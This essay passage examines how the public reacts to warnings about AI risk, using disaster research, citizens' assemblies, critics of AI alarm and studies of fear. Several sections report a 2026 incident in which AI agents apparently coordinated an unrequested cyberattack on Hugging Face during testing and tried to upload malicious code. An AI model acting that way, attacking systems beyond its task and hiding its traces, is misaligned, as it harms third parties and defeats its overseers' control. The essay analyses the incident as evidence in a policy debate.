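Disaster research began with a fear of panic. According to the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*, the American military wanted to know how civilians would react to a nuclear or biological attack, so it supported research on peacetime disasters, including a large project at the University of Chicago between 1950 and 1954. Enrico Quarantelli, who worked on that project as a student, helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963. The center sends teams to interview residents and officials soon after a disaster.

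"Panic" needs a definition because people use the word very widely, as Quarantelli (2001) notes in *The Sociology of Panic*. He had long used it to mean acute fear in which people lose self-control and flee without regard for anyone else. By that definition, someone who runs out of a burning building but holds the door for the next person is afraid but has not panicked.

The Center's researchers studied more than 500 events and found that panic in this narrow sense had very little practical importance, according to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*. When it did occur, it usually involved few people, ended quickly and did not spread. Similarly, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) writes that American investigators who studied the bombed cities of Germany and Japan found terror and anguish but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

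People usually panic only when they believe four things together, namely that they are about to be trapped, that the exits are closing, that only flight can save them and that nobody will help. When there is no way out, as in a sunken submarine, they tend not to panic. A warning about superintelligence doesn't create these conditions, since there is no exit to run for. It could still cause despair, which these studies did not set out to measure.

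Quarantelli (1988) acknowledged in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* that most of the field studies took place in the United States. People may also leave their own selfish acts out of an interview, but they have less reason to leave out other people's, and interviewers heard little about those either.

### The London bombings

On 7 July 2005, the psychologist John Drury was travelling to a London exhibition to present his research on emergency evacuations when he and a crowd of grumbling commuters had to leave the Underground. In *20 years since the London bombings*, Drury (2025) recalls learning only later that terrorists had attacked three trains and a bus. The bombers killed 52 people and injured more than 700.

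Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher then collected accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses, many from newspapers and websites and others from their own interviews and emails. They searched the accounts for signs of panic and selfishness, and for signs of help and unity. Passengers had sat in dark, smoky tunnels, often for a long time before rescuers arrived, and many thought they might die. Even so, helping was common and selfish behaviour was rare. Strangers bandaged wounds, shared water and comforted one another. Some survivors spoke of "panic", but they often meant screaming or fear, and went on to describe an orderly evacuation.

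The accounts probably make the crowd look somewhat better than it was, because journalists like stories of heroism and someone who pushed past the injured is unlikely to volunteer for an interview. But this bias seems too small to hide a stampede.

Drury's explanation starts from the fact that people can think of themselves as individuals or as members of a group. Commuters on a train normally ignore each other. When a bomb goes off, they realize they all face the same danger. This sense of common fate leads them to see the other passengers as "us". They then care about injured passengers and help them, sometimes at some risk to themselves. They also expect help from the others, which makes it safer to wait their turn or stop for a stranger. Seeing people help strengthens the feeling of unity.

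If this is right, people who feel more united with a crowd should help more. Drury and his colleagues interviewed 21 survivors of eleven emergencies and found that those who had identified strongly with the crowd reported more mutual help than those who had not. Drury and other colleagues later surveyed 1,240 people affected by the 2010 earthquake in Chile, and again found that people who felt a shared identity tended to give more support. Neither study proves whether the unity or the help came first, because people who have helped each other may feel united as a result, or may remember having felt united.

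The team concluded from the London study that the emergency services should treat a crowd as a resource and let it help protect itself, according to the University of Sussex's summary.

### Elite panic

If crowds behave this well, officials who expect them to riot may do more harm than the crowds. "Elite panic" is officials' fear of public disorder, which leads them to withhold information or use force. The writer Rebecca Solnit credits the term to Caron Chess and Lee Clarke in an interview reproduced in Schneier's *Elite Panic*.

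Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, distinguish between elites fearing that the public will panic, causing panic in others, and panicking themselves. They draw on many examples, including their own research on the anthrax attacks of 2001. They rightly call their argument "evocative, not definitive", because the examples show that elite panic happens but not how often.

New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina is a well-documented case. The levees failed on 29 August 2005, stranding thousands of people on roofs and in attics. Two days later Mayor Ray Nagin ordered 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and go after looters. Governor Kathleen Blanco announced that newly arrived troops had loaded rifles and would shoot to kill if necessary. Officials repeated stories of murder and of the rape of babies in the Superdome, the stadium where many residents had taken shelter.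 Reporters who checked a month later counted six deaths there, four from natural causes, one from an overdose and one an apparent suicide. Looting did occur in the city, some of it for food and water, but Nagin's order took rescuers away from people in danger of drowning.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Elite panic*, the sociologist Kathleen Tierney's signs of elite panic include acting on rumour, an obsession with looting and a willingness to use deadly force. The response to Hurricane Katrina showed all three. Drury and Cocking, in *7/7 and the promise of community resilience*, cite Solnit's account of how troops suppressed communities of survivors both after Katrina and after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906.

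One difficulty with the concept is that officials who hide bad news may be trying to prevent panic or to avoid blame, and will say they are preventing panic in either case. Research on crowds undermines that justification whatever their motive.

### What citizens decide when they have time

Staying calm on a smoky train takes a different ability from judging a disputed risk. The best evidence that the public can judge such risks comes from deliberation. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a representative sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small moderated groups that can question experts who disagree, and then repeat the survey. A control group answers the same questions without deliberating, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the news.

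In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend and had them discuss the issues that most divided the parties. The share of Republicans who supported making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply for legal status fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democrats moved away from some of their own side's more expensive proposals.

Discussion alone does not have this effect. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions with people from their own city. Most groups became more extreme, so the mixed membership, the briefings and the moderators seem to matter a lot. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) add that polarization is an incomplete measure, because everyone's opinion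 can shift in parallel while the same people remain at each end. They suggest also looking at whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one of the most recent assemblies on AI, held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing and able to attend. From these they drew 40 by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and politics. The participants spent two weekends listening to experts and politicians, choosing five issues, and writing 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI destroys jobs, and a label for human-made work.

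The proposals are sober, and participants rated the organisers highly for neutrality. Thirty-nine of the 40 completed an exit survey, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The change was statistically significant, but the report mentions no control group.

A gap in the assembly's proposals is more relevant to existential risk. In the survey beforehand, 63 percent of respondents said they were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their opening message, the participants ask for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of their 20 proposals is aimed at a catastrophic loss of control. They may have discussed the danger and judged other problems more pressing, or it may hardly have come up. The opening lecture covered the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, open models and Swiss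 projects, and the politicians talked about sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation.

Larger forums had similar results. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) compared participants from four countries with a control group of 1,108. After deliberating, more participants saw AI positively, and the views of chatbot users and non-users had moved closer together. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that in a later multi-country forum, participants' sense of AI's benefits also rose in several places. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70 to 84 percent.

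In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford organised with Meta, Microsoft and other companies. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to such uses if, for example, a person had to approve the final action. This is close to a proportionate response, since they wanted stricter safeguards where a mistake would do more harm.

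People who deliberated about AI in general tended to become more favourable to it, while the audience at Soares's Harvard talk became more worried. Both groups had learned something, so the difference suggests that the choice of briefing strongly influences people's conclusions. A "balanced" briefing is hard to define when experts disagree so widely about the danger, and a company that sells AI has an obvious interest in which questions a forum discusses.

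Citizens' assemblies are also limited by their scale. DemocracyNext, which promotes them, counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide but admits that they are slow and hard to scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a trade-off in which small groups have better discussions but reach fewer people. Most citizens will never attend an assembly and will hear about AI from the news, politicians and friends.

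Some advocates would therefore give assemblies real power. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly to slow AI development that would represent humanity as a whole and be independent of the leading companies and national governments. Citizens in an assembly could reasonably say how large a chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for faster cures or higher incomes, even though they cannot work out how likely extinction is. AI researchers have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable.

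### Why AI may be different

AI risk differs from a bomb on a train in three ways, each of which weakens a different part of Drury's mechanism. A bomb is visible, affects particular people in one place, and is over within hours, whereas AI risk is disputed, global, and has no clear end.

A sense of common fate depends on everyone recognising the same threat. In the tunnel, nobody disputed that there had been an explosion. With AI, some people expect extinction, others expect unemployment, and others think the whole subject is marketing. People who do not believe they are in danger have no reason to feel united with those who do. Those who are alarmed may instead unite against AI companies or sceptics, and a strong group identity could then make them less fair to outsiders.

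People who want to help also need something to do. A passenger can press a cloth to a wound, but a citizen frightened by AI risk who writes to a politician, joins a protest or changes careers may never learn whether it made any difference. Most of the people they would be helping are strangers on other continents or not yet born.

The risk from AI could also last for decades, and mutual support may fade over that time. Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris, psychologists who study disaster survivors, found that the support people give each other early on often declines as helpers tire, while survivors still need help.

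Disaster research gives another reason for doubt. The sociologist William Freudenburg used the term "corrosive community" for what often follows a technological disaster, such as a toxic leak, in which the damage is hard to see and someone is to blame. Residents disagree about how much danger they are in, sue, and lose trust in officials and in one another. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Steven Picou and his colleagues found that years of litigation kept people in the Alaskan fishing town of Cordova under stress. Identifiable companies are building AI for profit, so it looks more like an oil spill than an earthquake. Much of the evidence that people unite after disasters comes from events with no local culprit.

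### Covid-19 as the intermediate case

The pandemic resembles AI risk more than a bombing does, because the virus was invisible, global and long-lasting, and people argued fiercely about it. But as with a bombing, the deaths were real and countable, and there were obvious things to do.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most people cooperated. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data to compare visits to more than two million American businesses under different local rules within the same commuting areas. Consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. People began staying home before the orders came, and they stayed home more where more people had died, so their fear tracked local evidence of the danger. In Britain, about 750,000 people volunteered to help the health service within days, three times as many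 as it had asked for. Store shelves emptied mainly because many households bought a little more than usual. The market research firm Kantar found that only 3 percent of people who bought dried pasta took home extraordinary quantities.

Leaders often expected the public to react worse than it did. British officials worried in March 2020 that people would soon tire of Covid restrictions, and hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence. Two parliamentary committees later concluded that the government had underestimated how willing people were to comply. Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in February that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu, and in March that he liked to play it down to avoid causing panic. He may also have been thinking of the economy and the election.

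Cooperation then became harder. Anna Petherick and her colleagues followed behaviour in 14 countries from March to December 2020 and found that physical distancing declined somewhat while mask-wearing rose. "Fatigue" therefore only partly describes the change, since people gave up demanding habits sooner than easy ones. In British surveys that Louise Smith and her colleagues analysed, only about 43 percent of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated. Those in financial hardship were less likely to do so, probably because some could not afford to.

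Polarization did more damage, at least in the United States, where a shared danger did not keep the two parties united. Anton Gollwitzer and his colleagues used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day and found that between March and May 2020, counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 reduced movement and visits 14 percent less than counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. Jacob Wallace and his colleagues examined more than 538,000 deaths in Florida and Ohio. Once all adults could get a vaccine, the rate of deaths above the expected number was 43 percent higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats. They had no records of who was vaccinated, so they could not show that vaccination explains the whole gap.

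Ord's remark that unity lasted only a few months is therefore about right for American politics, but it is too harsh on the public in general, much of which kept up some precautions for far longer.

### What the view still supports

Fear of mass panic is a poor reason to hide AI risk from the public. People did not panic even over Covid-19, which was global, invisible and long-lasting. Officials may have better reasons for secrecy. For example, publishing a security flaw can help attackers, and news that a rival is close to superintelligence might make a government race harder to build it. If so, officials should give those reasons and accept scrutiny of them.

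The evidence also gives some confidence that people will accept large sacrifices for a limited time if they can see a danger and know what to do about it. A short pause after a serious AI accident would require this kind of response. Controls lasting decades would require a much longer effort than the London passengers or the public in 2020 made, so they would need laws, inspectors and money that do not depend on everyone continuing to feel threatened.

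Whether people can stay united about AI may depend on whether the parties take opposite sides, which they have not fully done so far. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that worry about AI crosses party lines. This unity may not last, since Americans were also more united about the virus in its first weeks than they were by that summer. A public that doesn't panic may also ignore the danger, so researchers have begun running experiments on how people respond to warnings about AI.

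## The view that the alarm itself is irrational

People who think the public takes the danger too seriously agree on little else. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes critical AI scholars, who want attention on surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias, from accelerationists, who think regulation is premature and a threat to innovation. The scholars generally want more control over AI companies, while the accelerationists want less. Other critics, many of them computer scientists, mainly think the extinction scenarios are badly argued. Together, these critics make three claims, any of which could be true even if the other two were false: that the scenarios rest on weak premises, that alarm draws attention from present harms and gives the companies more power, and that fear means giving up large benefits.

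### Weak premises

The fullest case against the premises is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge. They argue that an AI method can be invented suddenly, but that building products with it and getting people to use them usually takes decades. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories around it.

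Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a catastrophe requires people to give a system power before it has shown that it is reliable. In the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes all the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system would ever have enough power to do this. If a robot sent out for paperclips stole them to save time, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. An AI might also behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but they consider this an engineering problem that AI itself can help solve.

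They also object to estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Nobody has past cases or a precise model for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgments. They call the risk "speculative", meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They therefore want governments to prepare for shocks in ways that would be useful however AI turns out, such as protecting whistleblowers. They think restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and make a single failure more damaging.

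After the breach at Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan changed part of this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now see an urgent need for measures against loss of control, but they maintain that problems emerge gradually, since the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces.

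The admission about testing matters most. In the original essay, tests were supposed to keep unreliable systems out of the real world, but OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test. The point about gradual trouble is only partly reassuring, because the agents people catch are the clumsy ones. Still, it fits what happened, since people found out, investigated and demanded changes before anything much worse occurred.

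Critics' arguments that relied on AI's limited abilities have held up less well. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that after sixty years without self-improving or strategically misaligned AI, people should lower their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. That is sensible, but the same reasoning requires raising those estimates when hundreds of agents coordinate an attack that nobody asked for.

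An older argument has held up better. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out in Noema magazine in 2023 that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI that killed everyone would need fully automated mines, power plants and factories to keep itself running, and people would have many chances to intervene while someone built them. This is a good reason to doubt that a far-sighted AI would kill everyone soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI that doesn't plan for its own upkeep would.

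### Present harms and the companies' power

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied the same day that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They thought a person using AI recklessly or maliciously could do great harm long before a rogue AI could. They distrusted the executives for wanting to profit from the technology while being trusted to contain it, and for proposing regulations that would entrench their own companies. They argued that signatories who really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should have shut down their data centres.

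People who hold this view have mostly kept to it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who said in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI publicised the breach to make its technology look powerful and worth investing in. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) adds that OpenAI spotted warning signs months earlier but failed to act on them, and that dramatic stories about the agents distract from this failure.

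Thickstun's explanation fits the events of July better than those of the months that followed. Outside investigators have since confirmed that the agents coordinated an attack, and OpenAI has twice paused part of its training, which would be an expensive step to take just for publicity. Olson's complaint is stronger, but it isn't really a reason to be less alarmed, because a company's negligence adds to the danger if it ignores warning signs while building more capable systems.

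Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply, has softened somewhat. In 2026 he and Kapoor credited the AI safety community with keeping up pressure on the companies and said they have common ground with it on many policies.

### The cost of going without

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known defender of the third claim. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he compared fear of AI to earlier moral panics about new technology. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published a few months later, he wrote that slowing AI will cost lives and that letting people die this way is a form of murder. His firm invests in AI, so he stands to gain if people agree with him, but that doesn't affect whether slowing AI would cost lives.

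Whether his argument works depends on the amounts. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, so that a year's delay costs 6 million lives. Extinction would kill roughly 8 billion people. The delay then saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

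That is a low threshold, so a techno-optimist who opposes the delay on these grounds has to argue that the risk is tiny or that waiting would hardly reduce it. The second argument is quite plausible, since companies could spend the year buying chips and learn nothing about safety.

In 2023, Andreessen mostly made the first argument, reasoning that AI is a machine with no wants of its own. The breach makes this less reassuring, because the agents did harm that nobody had requested, and whether they "wanted" to made little difference to Hugging Face. The breach doesn't weaken the case that AI could bring large benefits.

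### Probability neglect

Critics of all three kinds can appeal to psychology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term "probability neglect" in a 2002 article, blamed it on strong emotion, which leads people to picture the outcome instead of weighing its odds. One of his main pieces of evidence was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which the odds hardly affected what people would pay to avoid an electric shock but strongly affected what they would pay to avoid losing money. The median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the median amounts were $1 and $18.

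Richards and colleagues see a similar mistake in the case for making extinction a priority. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the probability no longer matters. The objection is fair against anyone who reasons this way, but most of the case for precaution doesn't rely on infinite losses. Charles Jones's calculation, for example, puts a finite value on each life and still supports spending large sums. The medians of 5 or 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers also aren't the kind of remote odds that Sunstein mainly had in mind.

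*Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that called such warnings "fearmongering". It defends a more modest principle: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. Shutting down an industry should take much more evidence than giving a risk attention, because it is far more expensive.

Among critics of the alarm, Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", while Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has a sound basis for any estimate. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, critics can't show that the public is more frightened than the odds warrant. They would instead need to show that people's fear doesn't respond to probability. Researchers could test this by telling some people that the risk is 10 percent and others that it is one in 100,000, then comparing how worried they are.

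Critics sometimes explain the fear of AI by its origins. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes the claims that fiction has conditioned the public to fear AI and that the fear expresses male status anxiety. These explanations may be right, but they don't show that the fear is unfounded, since a person can acquire a true belief from a film, just as an investor can be right about a technology that makes him rich.

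### How a cascade works

In 1999, Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described a second mechanism, which they called an availability cascade. It starts with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people often hear a danger mentioned, it seems more likely to them, so they mention it too, and others hear about it more often.

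The process grows stronger because people who know little about a subject reasonably treat other people's statements as evidence. They may also keep doubts to themselves to avoid looking foolish or heartless, and their silence makes the agreement seem more complete than it is. Activists, journalists and companies can set off a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump, where they thought public alarm had gone far beyond the evidence of harm.

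Thousands of people can agree that a danger is real on very little evidence, without any of them being stupid or hysterical. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and each person privately gets a hint about it that is right two times in three. People speak in turn. The first two follow their hints and both say "danger". Even if the third person's hint suggests safety, the first two outweigh it, so she also says "danger". Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same. A thousand people now agree, but their agreement contains only the information in the first two hints. If there is no danger, those two hints will both be wrong one time in nine, and then everyone will be wrong.

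### September 2026 as a cascade

Someone who suspects a cascade could point to the events of 2026. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but according to Hindustan Times hardly anyone cared until OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. In August, two reports came out that together ran to nearly 130 pages, far more than most people would read. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then retold them as the rise and fall of "agent civilizations", with conspiracies and agents that sacrificed themselves for the group, and his version spread widely. In September, Coxon resigned, researchers backed him, and Amodei called for a slowdown.

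Each warning made the next one easier to give, although many of them relied on the same few incidents. A voter who heard ten warnings in two weeks could easily have counted them as ten pieces of evidence. Anyone with doubts might have stayed quiet to avoid seeming to defend a company that had lost control of its agents. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) blames the panicked reactions on people's willingness to believe the AI industry's claims about the power of its products.

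But the same sequence could occur if people were learning something. One difference is whether new evidence arrives or people just repeat the old. Here, new evidence did arrive. Investigators examined what the agents had done, and further incidents came to light, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. (Alarm makes people search harder for incidents, so the number of reports can rise faster than the number of incidents. The incidents still happened.)

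Dissenters also spoke out loudly in this case, evidently with little to deter them, whereas in a cascade they fall silent. Marcus (2026) attacked Patel's version within days in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, which cites a similar post by the neuroscientist Anil Seth that had already reached 685,000 views. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the tech community outside AI mostly blamed the companies' ineptitude and negligence.

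It also matters which beliefs changed. Kapoor and Narayanan were known for saying that AI is a normal technology, so they had good reason not to admit mistakes. They admitted some anyway, but only on subjects relevant to the incidents, such as testing and cybersecurity, which looks like learning. People who concluded from the same events that extinction was likely within ten years had much weaker evidence, since Hubinger had offered an opinion rather than a new finding.

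The alarm in September probably reflected both learning and a cascade. The public learned how poorly companies controlled their agents, but repetition may also have made the risk of extinction seem better established than it was. The two explanations should become easier to tell apart over the next year. If people are learning, concern should fall when outside inspectors find that the companies have their agents under control, and rise when they find that the companies don't. If it is mostly a cascade, concern will follow the amount of news coverage instead.

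### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Fear can do great harm even when the danger is real. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany immediately shut almost half of its nuclear power plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate the effects of the closures. They found that Germany replaced the lost electricity mainly by burning more coal and importing more power. They put the cost to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

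Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes an earlier working paper that gave about 1,100 additional deaths a year and a total cost of $12 billion. The published range is lower, so it is safer to treat the number of deaths as rough.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the policy worthwhile. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that a major accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, more than twice what the Japanese government has estimated for Fukushima. To justify €3 to €8 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent an annual accident risk of

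€3 billion ÷ €500 billion = 0.6 percent, up to €8 billion ÷ €500 billion = 1.6 percent.

By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. For ten reactors, that record implies about a 0.14 percent chance of such an accident each year, well under even the lower figure.

*German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* defends the nuclear phase-out, arguing that it sped up investment in renewable energy, which made clean technology cheaper worldwide, and that 82 percent of Germans supported it after Fukushima. But the new wind and solar plants could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power. *Nuclear phase-out* cites a simulation in which keeping the reactors until 2038 would have avoided 45 to 70 million tons of carbon dioxide. The point about public support is harder to answer. Many Germans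 had opposed nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had already legislated a phase-out, so this was more than a sudden panic. A democracy may choose to pay extra to avoid a risk its citizens especially hate, but they should know the consequences, and soot gets much less attention than radiation.

Critics of the alarm over AI can fairly cite this case as a warning that precaution can kill people, but it is a weaker guide to how cautious to be with AI. Regulators had thousands of reactor-years of experience with nuclear power, and they have no comparable record for AI. Germany could also have changed course after a mistake in either direction, which would be impossible after extinction.

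### Do warnings divert attention?

In Germany, a dramatic danger seems to have drawn attention away from a duller one that was killing people every year. Critics concerned about AI's present harms think that warnings of extinction similarly distract from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings have this effect on ordinary people.

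They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

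Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

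| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
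| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and in the first study more worried about immediate harm too. The only sign of distraction came from the second study, where participants who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. After adjustment, that result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The third study, run to replicate the earlier results, found a small change in the opposite direction, and its figures are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points. Participants in all groups still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

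This is good evidence against the simple idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they last read about. But the participants answered right after reading only five headlines, which is very different from seeing months of coverage. They could also rate every danger highly without having to give anything up.

Hearing time and research grants that legislators and funders spend on one danger are not available for another. Richards and colleagues were concerned about this because governments pass only so many laws each year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

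*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from immediate harms, because attention to those harms has held steady or even grown alongside such talk. But it might have grown faster without that talk. To find out, researchers would have to check what committees and funders with fixed time and budgets dropped when they took up existential risk.

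## Whether fear leads to denial, anxiety or action

Critics of the alarm think the public is too frightened of AI, while many campaigners worry that people who hear about extinction will be so frightened that they avoid thinking about it. Public health experts have argued about frightening messages for more than half a century. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

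Psychologists have suggested several reasons why someone might hear that AI could kill her and carry on as before. She may assume that bad things happen to other people, fail to grasp how fast the technology is improving, or avoid thinking about her own death. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others, though all of them sound plausible.

### Optimism about oneself

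The classic evidence for optimism bias comes from a 1980 study in which the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 American college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as an early heart attack.

In 2011, Tali Sharot and her colleagues tried to explain why such optimism persists when people learn the facts. Nineteen volunteers in a brain scanner estimated their chances of suffering various misfortunes, saw how common each one was, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the facts were better than expected than when they were worse. If people treat AI the same way, they will give more weight to experts who reassure them than to experts who frighten them.

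Both findings have met serious statistical objections. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 that Weinstein's method can make people look biased when they are not. Suppose a disease will strike 5 of 100 students, and they all know exactly who will get it. They compare their own risk with the average student's on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). Ninety-five correctly answer −3 and five correctly answer +3, so the average answer is

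(95 × −3 + 5 × 3) ÷ 100 = −2.7.

The group looks wildly optimistic, although nobody has made a mistake.

Punit Shah and his colleagues made a related criticism of Sharot's method in 2016. A healthy woman might believe that the average risk of heart disease is 40 percent and put her own at 20 percent. If she then learns that the average is 30 percent, Sharot's method counts this as bad news, because 30 percent is higher than her estimate for herself. But she has learned that the disease is rarer than she thought. When she sensibly lowers her own estimate, the experimenter concludes that she is ignoring bad news. Shah and his colleagues analysed five experiments in several ways and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied that the bias remained when they also asked people what they thought the average risk was, and the dispute is still open.

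Even if Weinstein was right, his finding doesn't apply well to extinction, which would kill everyone. A person who thinks she is less likely than her neighbour to lose her job to AI can hardly think she is less likely to die if the whole species does. She may be too hopeful about humanity's chances, but that is a different bias and needs its own evidence. The newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk accepted bad news readily.

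### Underestimating growth

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think this is one reason scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic to the public.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can handle doubles every six months. After a year it can handle four-hour tasks, a gain of three hours. Someone who expects it to gain three hours every year will predict that after five years it can handle tasks of

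1 + 5 × 3 = 16 hours,

or two working days. But five years contain ten doublings, so the right answer is

2¹⁰ = 1,024 hours,

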